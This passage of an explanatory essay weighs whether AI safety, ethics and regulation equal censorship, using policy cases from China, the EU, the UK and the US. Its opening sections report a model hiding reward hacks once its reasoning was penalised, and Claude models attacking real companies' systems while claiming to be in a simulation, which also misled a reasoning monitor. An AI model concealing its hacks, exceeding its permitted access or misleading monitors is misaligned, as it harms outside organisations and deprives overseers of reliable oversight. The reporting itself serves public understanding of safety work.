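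In fact the signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end. If the signs reflect how much hacking occurred, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer affected the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence. This was one small run, and it wasn't part of any model that Google released. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, so in this case a safety team had a practical reason to leave a model's reasoning unrestricted.

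### When Claude broke into real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. It had disclosed three of them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and found the fourth in August. In each case the model was attempting a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a hidden piece of information in a fictional scenario. It was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was still connected to the internet.

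Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but attacked it on the assumption that sharing a name with the fictional company in the exercise made it a permitted target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. It wrote throughout that it was in a simulation. Yet when Anthropic reran the episode with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

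In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that they also involved misalignment, because the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue and were reckless about harm. Someone who agrees with Andreessen that AI is simply a tool could prefer the July account, in which people set up a test badly and the software did as instructed. Anthropic's later conclusions partly support that account, since it found that the models never pursued a goal beyond the exercise and believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. But nobody at the company wanted Claude to attack strangers, and a separate research model of about the same ability stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real. Alignment is about whether a model stops at that point, which has nothing to do with filtering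 offensive speech.

The incidents also suggest that filters can do useful safety work when they look for attacks instead of opinions. Anthropic had switched off the models' usual cybersecurity safeguards for the tests, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The safeguards that ship with a later model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth. Anthropic still treats alignment as a separate layer, because it wants a model to behave properly when the other layers fail. For example, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that nothing was real led the monitor to the same conclusion.

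## Testing the equation on laws and institutions

Engineers distinguish between aligning a model and filtering its answers, but a government could write a single law covering both. Andreessen's claim would then be closer to the truth about policy than about technology. The table applies the four definitions to five cases. "Partly" means that some of a case's aims or provisions fit the term.

| Case | AI regulation | AI ethics | AI safety | Censorship |
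|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules for generative AI (2023) | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| EU ban on "nudification" apps (December 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| European Commission's power to evaluate general-purpose models (August 2026) | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Safety teams and outside auditors at six US companies (2026) | No | No | Yes | No |
| An employer's audit of its hiring software for bias | Only where a law requires it | Yes | No | No |

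### Two laws about output

China's rules fit Andreessen's description best. Since August 2023, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* have required generative AI offered to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbidden it to produce content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Companies must screen and retrain their models to prevent illegal content. Before releasing a service that could sway public opinion, they need approval from the state's internet regulator. The measures exempt research that isn't offered to the mainland public. They also cover privacy and public safety, so the table has "partly" under ethics and safety.

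In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

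Models that learn from a censored internet might refuse or make mistakes without any order from the state. But the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, and a model's country of origin mattered more than the language of the question. ChatGLM refused least among the Chinese models and was the only one released before the rules took effect. Its academic origins might also explain the difference, though, and Pan and Xu warn that their study can't prove that the rules caused the refusals. Even without that proof, the rules are censorship because they forbid political opinions.

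The European Union's ban on nudification apps also restricts what AI may produce. It took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The provision, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person who hasn't given explicit consent. Another clause covers child sexual abuse material. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers need technical safeguards, such as abuse detection, to stay on the market (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

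The ban on realistic sexual fakes is regulation. It is also ethics, because it protects people's privacy, and safety, because it prevents misuse. Whether it is censorship depends on whose wishes count. One person wants to make the picture, another may want to look at it, and the state forbids it, which fits Scott Alexander's definition. But that definition leaves out the woman in the picture, whom the ban exists to protect. Someone might still object that a realistic sexual fake of a politician can be satire, which the ban would prohibit, though it would allow a drawn caricature. Andreessen has accepted that some restrictions are unavoidable and gave child pornography as an example, so he could hardly object to the whole ban.

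Starting the same day, existing generative AI systems also had to mark their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form, a requirement that regulates output without removing any of it.

### Safety and ethics without a speech rule

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, and penalise companies that break the AI Act's rules. Checking whether a model would help someone attack a power station doesn't restrict any opinion. But the Act's definition of systemic risk also covers fundamental rights and "society as a whole", which is broad enough for a future Commission to misuse. If it ordered a company to suppress a lawful opinion on those grounds, the last column would need to change.

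Much of the recent AI safety policy in the United States has relied on promises from companies. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported in September that the vice-president had praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Six companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Companies that want the government's goodwill may feel some pressure to agree, but no binding rule requires them to. An auditor can also check a company's controls without affecting what its chatbot says about politics.

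A bias audit of hiring software compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it shortlists 30 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women, the women's selection rate is 60 per cent of the men's, and the auditor looks for the reason. The software may give weight to something irrelevant that more men have on their CVs. New York City has required such audits since 2023, so the same work there is both ethics and regulation. The audit doesn't stop anyone from saying or reading anything, whether or not the law requires it. Piantadosi's test of ChatGPT was also a kind of audit, but it led OpenAI to change what the chatbot said, which doesn't happen when the software only ranks applicants.

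### Ethics and safety researchers as rivals

Many people in AI ethics and AI safety regard each other as competitors, although Andreessen put the two fields on the same side. Roytburg and Miller describe two long-standing complaints. Critics of safety research say its focus on extinction takes money and attention from people AI already harms, while critics of ethics research say it calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" without telling an engineer what to change.

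Besides sorting papers by keyword, Roytburg and Miller mapped who writes with whom. They linked co-authors among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in their set, and 83.1 per cent of the links joined authors of the same type, safety or ethics. When they shuffled these labels at random, they found that the sorting was too strong to be chance. Chains of at most five co-author links connected 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels.

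About half of those authors had used keywords from both lists, so the 83.1 per cent figure depends heavily on how they are counted. The study also emphasises how few people connect the fields, with the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lying on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure under random labels was 86.4 per cent, so this mostly reflects how much any such network relies on its most prolific members. Researchers can also read and use each other's work without writing a paper together. The evidence supports a real social divide between the fields, with a good deal of exchange across it.

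The dispute between AI safety and AI ethics can be sharp. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) argues that safety has displaced ethics while ignoring anti-Black racism, and traces this neglect to the safety movement's intellectual roots. Silva used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of accepted papers and overtook ethics. Only 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers.

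The method produces some of that gap. Each paper could belong to only one category, and Silva defined ethics as research on the harms AI does to people and groups, so a safety researcher's paper on discrimination would probably have counted as ethics. But only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race at all, which the method doesn't explain as easily. Most companies' safety frameworks also set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for discrimination, though NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. People in ethics complain about being left out, which they would have little reason to do if safety and ethics were the same thing.

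### Two institutes with new names

On 14 February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists the institute's subjects as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, and states that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told Parliament in a written statement that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had. He said his department would handle bias elsewhere, including through a programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

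Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, disagreed that so little had changed. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he said the government had previously committed to tackling a wider range of harms through its own AI institute. If he is right, officials had used "safety" loosely enough to include ethics, and Andreessen was not the only person to combine the two. The government responded by separating them. Its institute would still deal with some forbidden content, but the government distinguished crime from opinion: a new team would look for ways to stop people from using AI to make child sexual abuse images.

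On 3 June 2025, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". His statement comes close to adopting Andreessen's equation as government policy. But the old institute had no power to impose binding rules, and Lutnick gave no example of censorship.

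CAISI's tasks are also mostly AI safety work under a different name. The center tests models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, makes voluntary agreements with developers, and looks for hidden back doors in foreign systems. But its task of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments does reflect Lutnick's complaint.

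The administration then gave CAISI, the successor to the government's AI safety institute, a job that is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's equation of safety with censorship. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the centre to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, and to publish the results where appropriate. In a letter to Lutnick, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing the results, and listed its leadership troubles, including a head who lasted four days (Khanna, 2026). Khanna is an opposition politician relying on press reports, but the directive itself is clear.

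### The order against "woke AI"

About seven weeks after Lutnick's statement, the same administration set conditions on what chatbots say. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order President Trump signed on 23 July, lets federal agencies buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that models must not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and that developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these terms and failed to fix the problem, the vendor pays for removing the system.

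Much of this resembles AI ethics. One of the order's examples is an image generator that changed the race of the Founding Fathers, and its definition of DEI includes discrimination by race or sex, which ethics researchers also study. But the definition also includes the concepts of "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which people disagree about in good faith. The government is taking a position when it demands neutrality but names only one side's ideas as dogma.

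Trump wrote in the order that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private marketplace, and the order lets vendors meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing their instructions to the model. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which tells agencies how to carry out the order, drops the words "such as DEI" from the second principle. Agencies must ask vendors for basic documents and a way for users to report bad answers. They may also ask which outputs the vendor filters, how it tests for political bias, and what it changed to satisfy foreign governments.

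The law firm Crowell & Moring called the guidance "relatively limited" and noted that it bans no particular model (*In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*). Other experts worried that rejecting models whose answers contradict the administration's views could harm free speech (Government Executive, 2025).

The contract language still allowed both readings. In autumn 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, removed most mentions of "unbiased AI principles" from its standard AI clause but kept the right to evaluate models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that she didn't know exactly what this meant and feared it could be code for refusing to work with a company over its content. Quinn Anex-Ries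 of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter clause left less room for "political weaponization", though still some. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported a firmer approach at the Pentagon, where an October memo made compliance mandatory and supplied contract language for enforcing it.

So a rule against bias can control speech if the state decides which ideas count as bias and withholds money on that basis. A government may choose what it buys, and a company remains free to sell a different model to everyone else. But training separate models is expensive, and a company that sells the same model to the Pentagon and the public has a reason to make its answers acceptable to officials. If a company changed its public chatbot to keep a contract, that would be good evidence of censorship. Until such a case appears, the order is best described as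 a disclosure rule that also carries a political threat. Andreessen's equation fits the order better than it fits most of the cases in the table, because the order combines regulation, a concern from AI ethics and pressure on speech.

### Andreessen and the government he backed

Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz supported Trump's 2024 campaign, partly over AI. In a podcast that July, Andreessen read out the Republican platform's promise to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI and support development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". Biden's order dealt largely with safety testing, security, privacy and discrimination, so the platform treated regulation of AI as a speech issue, as Andreessen had in 2022.

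In *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (June 2026), Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology blog Techdirt, returned to that podcast. He argued that Trump was now "shutting down AI" and that the two investors had wanted access to power all along. He quoted them complaining that Biden and the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission would not meet them, and then describing a three-hour dinner with Trump. The quotations show that access mattered a great deal to them, but not that their policy arguments were insincere. "Shutting down" is also a strong phrase for an administration that was still seeking voluntary commitments from AI companies three months later.

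The investors also argued on the podcast that the Biden White House had wrongly assumed that start-ups wouldn't matter and that only a few companies could build large models. Horowitz approved of Trump's view that AI was "very scary" but that America had to develop it ahead of China. He compared regulating AI in advance to outlawing cars because somebody might one day build one that does 500 miles an hour. He said that when problems that need regulation appear, "then we should regulate them".

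That is a reasonable position, and it would let them support some of the restrictions that Masnick held against them. It is also much more moderate than the equation. If AI regulation is censorship, it is still censorship when Trump imposes it or when it comes only after a real problem appears. Andreessen's warning to Weiss about political control of AI also applies to Trump, who dines with him and has put his own list of suspect ideas into the government's purchasing rules.
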